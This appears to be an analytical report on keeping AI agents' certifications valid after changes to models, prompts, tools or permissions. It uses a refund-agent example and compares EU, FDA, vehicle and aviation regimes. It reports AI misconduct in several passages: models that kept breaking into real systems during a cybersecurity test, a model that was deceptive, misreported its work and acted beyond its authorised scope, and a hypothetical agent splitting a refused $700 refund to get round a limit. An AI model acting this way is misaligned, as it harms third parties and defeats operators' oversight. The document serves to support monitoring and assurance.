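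If the retailer keeps its agent's instructions in a file, a fingerprint of that file will show whether anyone has edited it, but not whether another program adds text before the instructions reach the model. To detect a change like the one xAI describes, the retailer would have to record the complete text the model receives. That record would also show whether a supplier's update had shortened the conversation history.

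### A test with the wrong surroundings

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes some tests of hacking ability in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, the models did have access. In six runs, models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations without authorisation.

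The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew of the misconfiguration until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

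Each of the three incidents involved a different model. The oldest continued after recognising that its target was real, the second reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. The scenarios also differed, so the apparent improvement from one model to the next could come from the tasks as well as the models. Anthropic warns that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

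The incident matters to an assessor because test results depend on the conditions of the test. Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent against a payment service that everyone believes is a dummy. If the credentials reach the live service, the test can pay out real money. A harder mistake to notice is a dummy service that refuses large refunds when the live one doesn't. The agent's good record in testing will then not carry over, even though nobody has changed the agent. The assessor can catch both mistakes by checking how the connection behaves before relying on its description.

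### A regression found before release

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal tests, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The new version was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem one of "scope authorization".

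The same version was better in other ways. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, it completed more difficult tasks without help, wrote better and showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task meets resistance. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting through difficulty. If that is right, an agent's average score across all tests could rise while it becomes less likely to stay within its limits. For example, when the gateway refuses a $700 refund, a refund agent might stop with the old model but try two $350 refunds with the new one.

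*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as also objecting to how the model reports its work to the user. This matters to any operator who monitors an agent through its own summaries. After a change of model, the retailer should compare the payments the agent reports with the payment service's records.

The tests revealed the regression but not its cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI still had to investigate the cause when it cancelled the release, and it plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The news reports give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the new version was.

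### Cause and frequency

Controlled tests are better evidence of cause than incidents, which usually involve several changes at once. When Yeon and colleagues replace the retriever but keep the model, the tools and the attacker's method the same, the retriever probably explains a large difference in the result. Restoring the old GPT-4o brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but it doesn't distinguish the effects of the new reward, memory and fresher data. xAI's ablations came closer to isolating the cause because they tested individual instructions.

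Neither kind of evidence gives a rate for ordinary use. The 29.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra applies to simulated tasks that gave the model an opportunity to attack. If such an opportunity arose in 1 of every 10,000 real tasks and the model behaved as it did in the simulation, an attack would occur in about 1 task in 34,000, but nobody has measured how often these opportunities arise. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, but the models had been told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards, so this rate doesn't apply to a customer-service agent either.

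Incident reports also leave out the changes that went well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and one withdrawal is far too little data to estimate how often updates go wrong. Unnoticed failures are missing too, as Anthropic's would have been without its review. Incidents can show that a working system can fail, including in ways the test designers had not thought of. After April 2025, OpenAI added sycophancy to the tests a model must undergo before launch.

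An operator can combine the two approaches by running the old and new configurations on the same cases. For the refund agent, these could be a few hundred past requests, replayed with the payment service disconnected. If the new configuration refunds more often, the operator can restore the old parts one at a time until the difference disappears. This works only while the old parts are still available.

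### Changes the operator cannot refuse

The model is often the first part to become unavailable. OpenAI has announced that it will retire GPT-5.5 from Codex, its coding agent, on 14 October 2026. A company whose Codex agent was assessed with GPT-5.5 can't keep that configuration after that date, however well it performed. To compare the old model with a replacement inside Codex, the company has to run both before then, or at least save the old model's results on a fixed set of tasks.

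The replacement may not behave better. Both newer models did worse than GPT-5.5 in the AI Security Institute's simulations, although a company's coding tasks may never create a similar opportunity to attack.

Retirement notices give a date, but OpenAI gave no advance notice of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has admitted that its release notes contained too little about what had changed. An assessment of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 23 April would have been out of date two days later, when users no longer had that model. An assessment on 26 April would have been out of date by the middle of the following week, because OpenAI had corrected a mistake.

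## What law and regulated industries require after a change

Long before anyone deployed a language model, regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft had to set rules for when an approval stops covering software that the manufacturer has changed. The EU now has a similar rule for AI. These regimes differ in what they certify, which changes reopen the assessment, who decides, and when the approval lapses.

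### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need independent safety assessment (Annex I). The others are intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement (Annex III). Refunds are not on that list, so the rules below would probably not apply to the refund agent. They would apply if the same retailer used an agent to rank job applicants.

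Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the definition in Article 3(23) of a change that reopens this assessment:

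substantial modification = a change after release
 AND the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment
 AND (it affects compliance with the requirements OR it modifies the intended purpose)

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using it.

Recital 128 of the EU AI Act is broader than the Act's definition. Under the recital, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The definition requires that the change does affect compliance, which a provider may not know until it has run the tests. Recitals help to interpret an article but don't override it, so a provider could argue that it may wait for proof, though relying on that argument is risky.

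CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to a retailer that bought a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | How the definition applies |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably substantial, unless the first assessment covered it |
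| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Unclear, since only the group of people affected has grown |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings | Unclear, since the risk may change although the code has not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

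The last row describes the most common change to an agent, and the Act gives no definite answer for it. CERRE wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to list examples on both sides of the line and to cover changes to tools, system prompts, filters and human oversight as well as models. Its analysis appeared in a series that CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to, so some companies that would have to follow the guidelines were involved in the series.

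### Changes that the provider planned

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning for a change in the first one. The Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment. Article 43(4) adds a more specific exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

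A recruitment agent that moves to a new model has not learned anything in use, so its provider would have to rely on the general definition. That definition doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be. If the provider writes in the first assessment only that "the model will be replaced from time to time", it has foreseen the replacement but has not shown that the system will still comply afterwards. CERRE points out that the provider chooses how broadly to write the first assessment, and that this choice determines who bears the burden of later ones. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, a cautious provider would name the tests that a new model must pass.

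A planned change to one AI system can also make other systems that depend on it perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the same score now refers to a different patient population, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. The ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

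Draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk treat connected systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This extends to agents that coordinate linked actions. The rule prevents a provider from splitting a high-risk agent into harmless-looking parts, but it doesn't settle which of four vendors must reassess the whole system after one of them updates its part.

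### Who decides, and which certificates expire

Under the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment. Article 43 does not call for an independent body in these cases, so the provider also makes the first judgement on whether a later change is substantial. Market surveillance authorities can intervene afterwards. Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III, as their provider must use a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure.

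Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems, and the provider can have them extended after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault in time. These limits apply only to certificates from notified bodies. A recruitment agent that its provider assessed internally has no such certificate, so the four-year limit doesn't apply. The provider must still monitor the agent, but it needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

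Notified bodies will also need people who understand agents. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), introduced codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. It puts "Agentic AI" in a category for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

### When the EU rules start to apply

The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The duties of providers and deployers start on the same dates. The article on certificates has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* notes, but the requirements that a certificate would confirm do not yet bind anyone.

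Systems already on the market before the relevant date get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. If a vendor releases a recruitment agent in 2026 and does not change its design, the high-risk rules would not apply to it in January 2028. If the vendor then made a significant design change, the agent would have to meet all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

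The grace period gives vendors a reason to avoid updates, including ones that would make an agent safer. But they may not be able to avoid updates for long, because model suppliers retire old versions. The amendment doesn't specify whether a replacement model counts as a significant change in design. That phrase also differs from the definition of substantial modification, so a provider can't assume that the two tests always produce the same result.

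### When a deployer becomes the provider

A company that uses a high-risk system under its own authority is a deployer and has lighter duties than the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the retailer connected a general-purpose assistant to its applicant database and had it rank candidates, the retailer would take on the provider's duties even though it had not trained the model.

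The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but under the amended article it must give the new provider the technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of general-purpose assistants has an obvious reason to include this ban in its terms, and the retailer would then have to assess the modified system without the vendor's help.

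Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model or tools, covering the information and access the provider needs to comply. The provider of a recruitment agent could use this agreement to require notice before a model changes. If such a clause had covered GPT-4o when it changed in April 2025, an operator would at least have known when to test again.

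Two gaps remain. The first is that under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model does not always become the provider of the modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification that falls short of creating a new model, so the model's documentation may go out of date without anyone having a duty to correct it. The second gap concerns agents that gradually take on high-risk work. CERRE considers a general assistant whose supplier adds planning and tool use. The assistant might then contribute to a hiring decision although nobody deployed it for hiring. Article 25 depends on somebody changing the assistant's purpose, which nobody has done in this example.

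### The FDA's change control plans

US medical-device law has more developed rules for planned changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

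An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a change control plan. The software helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. It shows them how to move the probe and estimates whether the image is good enough for a diagnosis.

To see how the three parts would work for such software, suppose the manufacturer expects to retrain the component that rates image quality. The plan would describe that change and rule out others. It would specify the test images, the cardiologists' ratings that serve as the correct answers, and the minimum agreement with those ratings that the retrained version must reach. The impact assessment might identify a risk that ratings become less accurate for patients with obesity, so the plan would require a separate result for them. The manufacturer could release the new version if it passed every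 test; otherwise, the old version would stay in use. A version that also guided lung scans would be outside the plan, and the manufacturer would have to consider a new submission.

The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. This is the main difference from internal assessment under the EU AI Act, where the provider writes the plan, decides whether it is specific enough and later judges whether a change fits it.

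### Software versions in approved vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for cars and other road vehicles. An authority normally approves a type of vehicle, not each car, and the regulation connects that approval to the software as follows:

1. An authority assesses the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
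2. The manufacturer gives the software relevant to an approval an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the technical regulation concerned. For steering, which has Regulation No. 79, X is 79.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses and records whether it affects any approved system.
4. If the update requires an extension of the approval or a new one, the manufacturer obtains it from the authority and changes the identifier.

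An update that changes the navigation screen's colour does not change the steering identifier. An update that changes how strongly the car corrects its course may require an extension to the approval, and a new identifier would then show that the car runs software under a different approval. Inspectors can read the identifier through a standard connection in the vehicle and compare it with the approval. The manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions that each identifier covers.

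The identifier is useful because it changes only when the approval does. A fingerprint of every file in the refund agent's configuration would change even when someone corrected a spelling mistake in an email template. But the vehicle identifier depends on the manufacturer's judgement in step 3. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that an update is irrelevant, the identifier stays the same and the inspector sees nothing unusual. The regulation therefore also requires a certificate for the process the manufacturer uses to make these judgements.

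An undated model name stays the same when the supplier replaces the model behind it. A car manufacturer that treated the steering identifier this way would breach the regulation.

### Aviation's test of effect

Aircraft developers use software tools to generate code or check it, and a faulty tool could insert an error or miss one. DO-330 is the aviation standard for qualifying such tools, that is, for showing that a developer can rely on their output. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises an earlier account of when a tool must be requalified:

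- If the tool, its requirements, its operating environment and the level of assurance are all unchanged, the developer can reuse the qualification.
- If only the environment has changed, the developer can reuse it after showing that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, an impact analysis determines which parts of the qualification remain valid and which the developer must renew.

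A developer has to requalify a tool's function if a change affects the relation between the tool's output and the certification objectives that the output supports, regardless of the change's size. Suppose a tool compares flight-control test results with expected values. Redesigning its menus might alter thousands of lines of code without affecting the comparison. A one-character edit that makes the tool accept differences of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would let faulty results pass, so the developer would have to requalify the comparison function.

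The same test suits the refund agent's gateway. Changing `<` to `<=` loosens the $500 rule, while a complete rewrite may loosen nothing. Cedar's solver can determine whether a change loosens the rule.

DO-330 also requires the developer to show that the old qualification still applies after a change, and the qualification doesn't count until then. The EU definition has no such rule, so a provider that performs no analysis may carry on until an authority objects. Operators of AI agents often can't tell what a supplier has changed. For agents, the aviation rule is safer but more expensive, because every unexplained update would suspend the certificate.

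### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it covers | What reopens the assessment | Who judges first | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal assessment | One system for one intended purpose | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the purpose | The provider | No fixed date |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same | The same | The provider, with the notified body able to withdraw the certificate | After four or five years at most |
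| FDA change plan | A device together with its planned changes | A significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | No fixed date |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | A vehicle type and the manufacturer's update process | An update that affects the approval | The manufacturer, whose process an authority has certified | Process certificate after three years at most |
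| DO-330 | A tool in a given environment | A change that affects what its output can prove | The developer, who must justify reuse | On a change, unless the developer shows that it still applies |

Each of these regimes requires someone to examine a change when it happens. Where there is also an expiry date, it limits how long a mistaken judgement can last.

### What exists for agents and their developers

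Certification schemes for AI agents cover less. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The standard requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, but the organisation carries it out. The retailer could therefore hold a valid certificate on the day it moved the refund agent to an untested model. The certificate would be evidence that the retailer has a procedure for such changes, but it wouldn't show whether the new configuration works.

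AIUC-1, a twelve-month certificate, comes closest to assessing a particular agent, but the agent can run on a new model for weeks before the next quarterly test.

In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to limit what an agent can access, make people accountable for it, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Organisations that follow the framework receive no certificate that could lapse. NIST started an initiative on standards for agents in the same year, which produces guidance and technical standards but does not approve configurations.

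Illinois SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers starting in 2028. The retailer could learn something from an audit about the company that supplies its model, but the audit would not cover the retailer's instructions, its credentials for the order database or its $500 rule.

A retailer could buy a model from an audited developer, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follow Singapore's guidance, and still have no independent evidence about the agent it is running today. An AIUC-1 assessment could supply that evidence, but only for the configuration the assessor last tested.

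### Whether the comparison with agents holds

The older regimes depend on engineers being able to identify what changed and what the change affects. A car manufacturer can list the functions altered by a steering update and trace which other functions use them. EU guidance on product rules also relies on this ability, because, as CERRE explains, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

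The retailer has no such list for a new language model. The supplier may have changed billions of parameters, and no one can work out from them how the agent will treat a customer who insists on a refund. Anything about how the agent behaves might have changed, so the retailer has no obvious tests to skip. Aviation regulators have had the same problem with machine learning. Zietsman quotes a report for the EU's aviation safety agency, which found that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

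Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the documents that govern an agent, such as its system prompt, because a document stays fixed until someone edits it. Each document would state the conditions under which it expires and the evidence that supports it, which would help an assessor find outdated instructions. But Zietsman is promoting his own framework for such documents, and even complete instructions don't ensure that a model follows them.

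The objection applies mainly to the model, the central part of an agent's configuration. The older methods suit permissions and coded rules, because when the retailer changes one, it usually knows what it has changed, and for rules without memory the solver can calculate the effect exactly.

For that part, the FDA's plans suggest a better answer, because they don't require anyone to predict how the software will behave after a change. The manufacturer of the ultrasound software can't foresee the parameters of its retrained model either. It commits in advance to a test, a pass mark and a consequence of failure. The retailer could do the same by assembling 300 past requests that its staff have already decided, and requiring a new model to make no wrong refund on any of them. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of passing would be:

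0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

A model that passed would thus probably have an error rate below 1% on requests like these, whatever had changed inside it.

This approach works less well for an agent than for the ultrasound software. Rating an image is one narrow task, and cardiologists can supply the correct answer. The refund agent also writes emails, interprets complaints and chooses what to try after a refusal. A plan covers only the conduct that its tests measure, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update got through because its tests didn't measure sycophancy. The 300 requests must also resemble future requests, which could change suddenly after a product recall.

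An FDA plan also assumes that the manufacturer can keep the old version if the new one fails. The retailer often can't, because its supplier decides when to retire the old model. A change plan for an agent would therefore need a fallback for when the new model fails and the old one is gone, such as sending every refund to staff until a model passes.

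## How an agent's certificate can be tied to its configuration

A change plan with a fallback helps only if somebody notices that the configuration has changed. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe certification as making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. To revoke a claim in time, the operator and the assessor have to connect it to the configuration. They can do this in six steps:

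1. List every part of the configuration and record a hash of each.
2. Link each certified claim to its evidence, and the evidence to the parts and assumptions it depends on.
3. Detect a change in a part or an assumption.
4. Find the claims that the change could affect.
5. Retest those claims.
6. Renew, narrow, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### Hashing the parts

Editing a file almost certainly changes its hash, the short fingerprint of its contents. For the refund agent, the retailer could hash each of the seven parts of the configuration and then hash the results together:

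H = h(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₇)

Here h is the hash function, h₁ to h₇ are the hashes of the parts, and ‖ joins them end to end. If H for the running agent differs from H on the certificate, the separate hashes show which part changed.

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) built such a system for the files that steer coding agents. A lockfile lists the approved hashes, and software checks each file against it at installation. Each entry in the audit log includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Madatha also examined 6,145 agent files from public code repositories and found that about 10% were exact copies of files in independent repositories. If one of those files contains a bad instruction, matching hashes can identify the other agents that use it.

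But some changes leave every hash the same:

| Part | What the retailer can hash | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's name in the settings | The model that the supplier runs under that name |
| Instructions | The instruction file | Text that other software adds later |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and arguments | The code behind a tool that another company hosts |
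| Permissions | The agent's roles and credentials | What the order database lets those roles see |
| Memory | The rules for what the agent may save | The notes themselves |
| Surrounding software | Installed packages and settings | Updates to hosted services |
| Policy set | The rules and the gateway's mode | Facts that the rules read, such as a list of approvers |

Memory needs a different approach because it may change with every conversation. Chan and colleagues treat each running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and memory, as a separate instance. No assessor can test every instance of the refund agent, so the certificate can instead cover every instance whose notes follow stated rules, provided the tests include unhelpful notes, such as a note that a customer deserves leniency.

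A silent model update is harder to detect. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes hashing an agent's architecture and weights (its learned parameters) and voiding its certification if the hash changes. This works for a company that runs the model on its own machines, but a customer of a hosted model never receives the weights. Kainan and Hershman's proposed log has a field for the model that actually ran, but it is filled in only "if known", which depends on what the supplier reports. Signing the log doesn't solve this. They note that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the record is complete or true.

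The retailer therefore has to monitor the agent's behaviour for signs of silent updates. It could send the agent the same 50 requests every night, with the payment service disconnected, and count the refunds. A language model's answers vary, so one extra refund would mean little, but a jump from 20 refunds to 35 would justify suspending the certificate. The test would probably miss a small shift.

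### Linking each claim to its evidence

The Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose for financial firms has a place for these links. They write the complete Profile of a deployment D as:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

S(D) is the operating boundary described earlier. E is the evidence, F is the minimum performance levels, and V is the validity period and the events that end it early. I identifies the issuer, the subject and the method. The Profile also records whether each fact comes from a measurement, the running configuration, a document or a statement from the owner. If a policy document specifies read-only access but the agent's credential allows writing, the Profile must show the conflict.

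The refund agent's certificate might contain four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't refund $500 or more without approval | Analysis of the rules and a test refund through the gateway | Policy set, permissions, gateway and payment service |
| Fewer than 1% of its smaller refunds are wrong | 300 requests that staff have also decided | Model, instructions, tools, memory, harness and the mix of requests |
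| Its emails don't reveal other customers' data | A sample of emails that people have read | Model, instructions, tools, memory and any model judge |
| Staff properly review larger refunds | Approval logs and planted errors | Staff, their workload and how the agent presents its case |

The idea of planting errors comes from Hsu and colleagues, who suggest occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal and measuring how often they catch it. The last column of the table is most useful after a change. For example, if the retailer replaces the model, the assessor can keep the first claim and review the other three.

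Shajari makes a further distinction in a method called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA). An item of evidence e counts at time t only if it passes two tests:

e counts ⇔ Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent, the services it depends on and its surroundings. Suppose that the 300 test requests contain few complaints about safety, and then the retailer recalls a dangerous lamp. The test result is still valid, because the agent did produce it, but it may not apply to the angry messages that now arrive, so the agent needs testing on new requests. If the retailer instead discovers that somebody recorded the staff decisions incorrectly, the evidence is invalid even though the agent and its customers haven't changed, and the records need correcting.

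### From a change to a decision

Once the links exist, software can follow them from a changed part to the claims that depend on it. Shajari treats a link as a reason to evaluate the claim again, without assuming the claim is broken. The agent's authority changes only if the new evaluation supports a different level.

Hsu and colleagues use a simpler device, a machine-readable invalidation list of changes that would ordinarily void a Profile. These include a new domain, a class of action with more serious consequences, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate work, and any change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. Nobody can rule out such an effect in advance for a new language model, so every model replacement probably belongs on the list.

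The assessor can then renew the certificate for the new configuration if the evidence still supports every claim, or narrow it, perhaps to refunds below $100, if the evidence supports only some of them. The assessor can also suspend the certificate while tests are under way, or withdraw it if a claim has failed. Other parties also need to learn of the decision. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn them about agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without HTTPS.

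The decision also has to affect the agent's permissions. In ACCA, the operator sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and a policy determines how much of that authority the current evidence justifies. New evidence can restore lost authority but can't raise it above the ceiling. Each change in authority gets a new number, called an epoch.

In Shajari's example, a queued trading order has approval under epoch 41. New evidence then lowers the agent's limit and the epoch becomes 42, so the enforcement point rejects the order. It can proceed only after a complete new approval under epoch 42. Nobody has edited the policy, so a system that revoked approvals only after policy edits would have let the order through. The same problem would arise if a $450 refund were waiting when a failed test reduced the refund agent's limit to $100.

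A second, optional version number covers changes that affect a single action. If a manager withdraws approval for one $700 refund, the agent's general authority stays the same, but the payment service must not use the old approval.

Shajari tested the prototype only in simulated trading. It reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, ignored changes that didn't matter, and rejected outdated orders at a local gateway. These tests show that the logic works as designed in one setting. With a real payment service, the agent's authority could change between the comparison and the payment unless the service handles both as one step. ACCA also can't respond to a change that nobody reports to it, such as a silent model update.

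### Expiry by date, by event and by measured drift

A fixed expiry date covers changes that nobody notices, because it requires no detection, but it may come late. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day of a twelve-month certificate, the changed agent runs for an average of six months before the certificate expires. Expiry by event can take effect immediately, but only if somebody detects the change. Measuring drift in the agent's decisions can reveal a problem whatever its cause, including a change in the customers, but the agent may already have made many bad decisions by then.

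Hsu and colleagues end a Profile on a set date or when a listed event occurs, whichever comes first. They also mention having a Profile lapse every N days unless someone renews it with fresh information. An operator that uses a hosted model should add a measure of drift, because the supplier may update the model without any event the operator can see.

Baxi proposes making certification fade gradually. An agent's effective score t months after certification is:

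effective score = certified score × e^(−λt)

λ is the rate of decay. Baxi describes the decline as "initially slow" and says that it then accelerates, but the formula does the opposite. With a rate of 0.1 a month, a score of 100 falls by 9.5 points in the first month and by only 3.2 in the twelfth. Each month removes the same percentage of what remains, so the largest loss always comes first. A formula such as e^(−(λt)²) would start slowly, with a loss of 1.0 point in the first month and 8.5 in the seventh.

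Correcting the curve would leave a larger problem, which is that the formula uses no information from after the test. In Baxi's scheme, an agent keeps a given level of authority while its effective score stays at or above a threshold θ. Its authority therefore lasts for:

t = ln(certified score / θ) / λ

With the same rate and a threshold of 80, a score of 90 lasts 1.2 months and a score of 100 lasts 2.2 months. The decay therefore makes certificates expire later for agents with better scores. That may be a reasonable way to reward a margin of safety, but choosing λ would require data on how quickly agents drift. Mirto and colleagues found little research on this when they counted papers on whether results stay valid over time.

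Baxi's random audits are more useful because they collect new evidence. The chance of an audit in each period grows with the time since the last one:

chance of audit = 1 − e^(−μ × time since last audit)

μ is higher for agents with more authority. If μ is 0.1 per week, the chance is about 10% one week after an audit and 39% after five weeks. An agent that fails immediately drops to the level of authority that its new score supports.

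### Re-auditing with a Wilson bound

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) describe a re-audit in more detail. They certify words that two agents share, not the agents themselves. For example, if one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases, both need to apply the term the same way. The auditor shows both agents the same events, counts how often they contradict each other, and certifies the term if an upper bound on the contradiction rate is low enough. The auditor later repeats the test with fresh events and revokes the certification if the new bound is too high.

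The retailer could compare the refund agent's decisions with those of its staff in the same way. If they disagree on c of k requests, the observed rate is p̂ = c/k, and the Wilson upper bound is:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. If the certificate allows at most 5% disagreement and the retailer checks 300 new requests, 8 disagreements give a bound of 4.7% and the certificate stands. With 9, the bound is 5.1% and the certificate fails, even though the observed rate is only 3%. The stricter test allows for the chance that the sample was unusually favourable.

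Schoenegger and colleagues also require both agents to give a definite answer in a minimum share of the cases. The retailer would need a similar rule, because otherwise the agent could keep its certificate by referring every difficult request to staff.

In a simulation with two agents and six colour words, Schoenegger and colleagues changed how one agent used a word. Disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6% without re-audits. With re-audits, the protocol removed the affected word and disagreement returned to about 2%, but the average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. An assessor could likewise withdraw one claim about the refund agent and leave the others in force. The simulation doesn't show how often a real agent needs auditing, because the researchers chose when the change happened.

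### What a clean test proves

For rare and serious errors, an assessor should use an exact bound instead of Wilson's approximation. Yeon and colleagues use one, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to cap an agent's pass rate. Applied to violations, it caps the violation rate, which is what a certificate needs. If n independent runs contain no violations, the 95% upper bound p is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

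| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Zero violations in 300 runs therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. If the retailer issues 40,000 refunds a year, nearly 400 could still be wrong. A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%, and the retailer would need 473 runs with only one violation to bring it down to 1%. The Wilson formula gives 0.89% for 300 clean runs, which is slightly too favourable because an agent with a true rate of 0.9% would complete 300 runs without a violation about 6.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

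The runs also have to be independent and resemble real requests. Running 30 requests ten times each produces 300 results but covers only 30 situations. If the agent fails on requests written in Spanish and none of the 30 is in Spanish, repeating them won't reveal the failure.

A full test after every edit would be expensive, so the retailer could use a cheaper screening test to decide when to run the full one. Yeon and colleagues' results suggest that a short test can find a serious weakness but will understate it. In their distractor test, the bound on the pass rate was 0.50 after one round of misleading tools and 0.20 after ten.

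The retailer's screen could be 60 saved requests, including those that came closest to misleading earlier versions of the agent. The screen would catch at least one violation about 95% of the time if a change raised the violation rate on requests like these to 5%, but only about 45% of the time if the rate rose to 1%. Because the screen would often miss a 1% rate, passing it is not enough to recertify a new model, though failing it is a good reason to run the full test.

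### Four changes to the refund agent

| Change | What the assessor can keep | What to retest | Until the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
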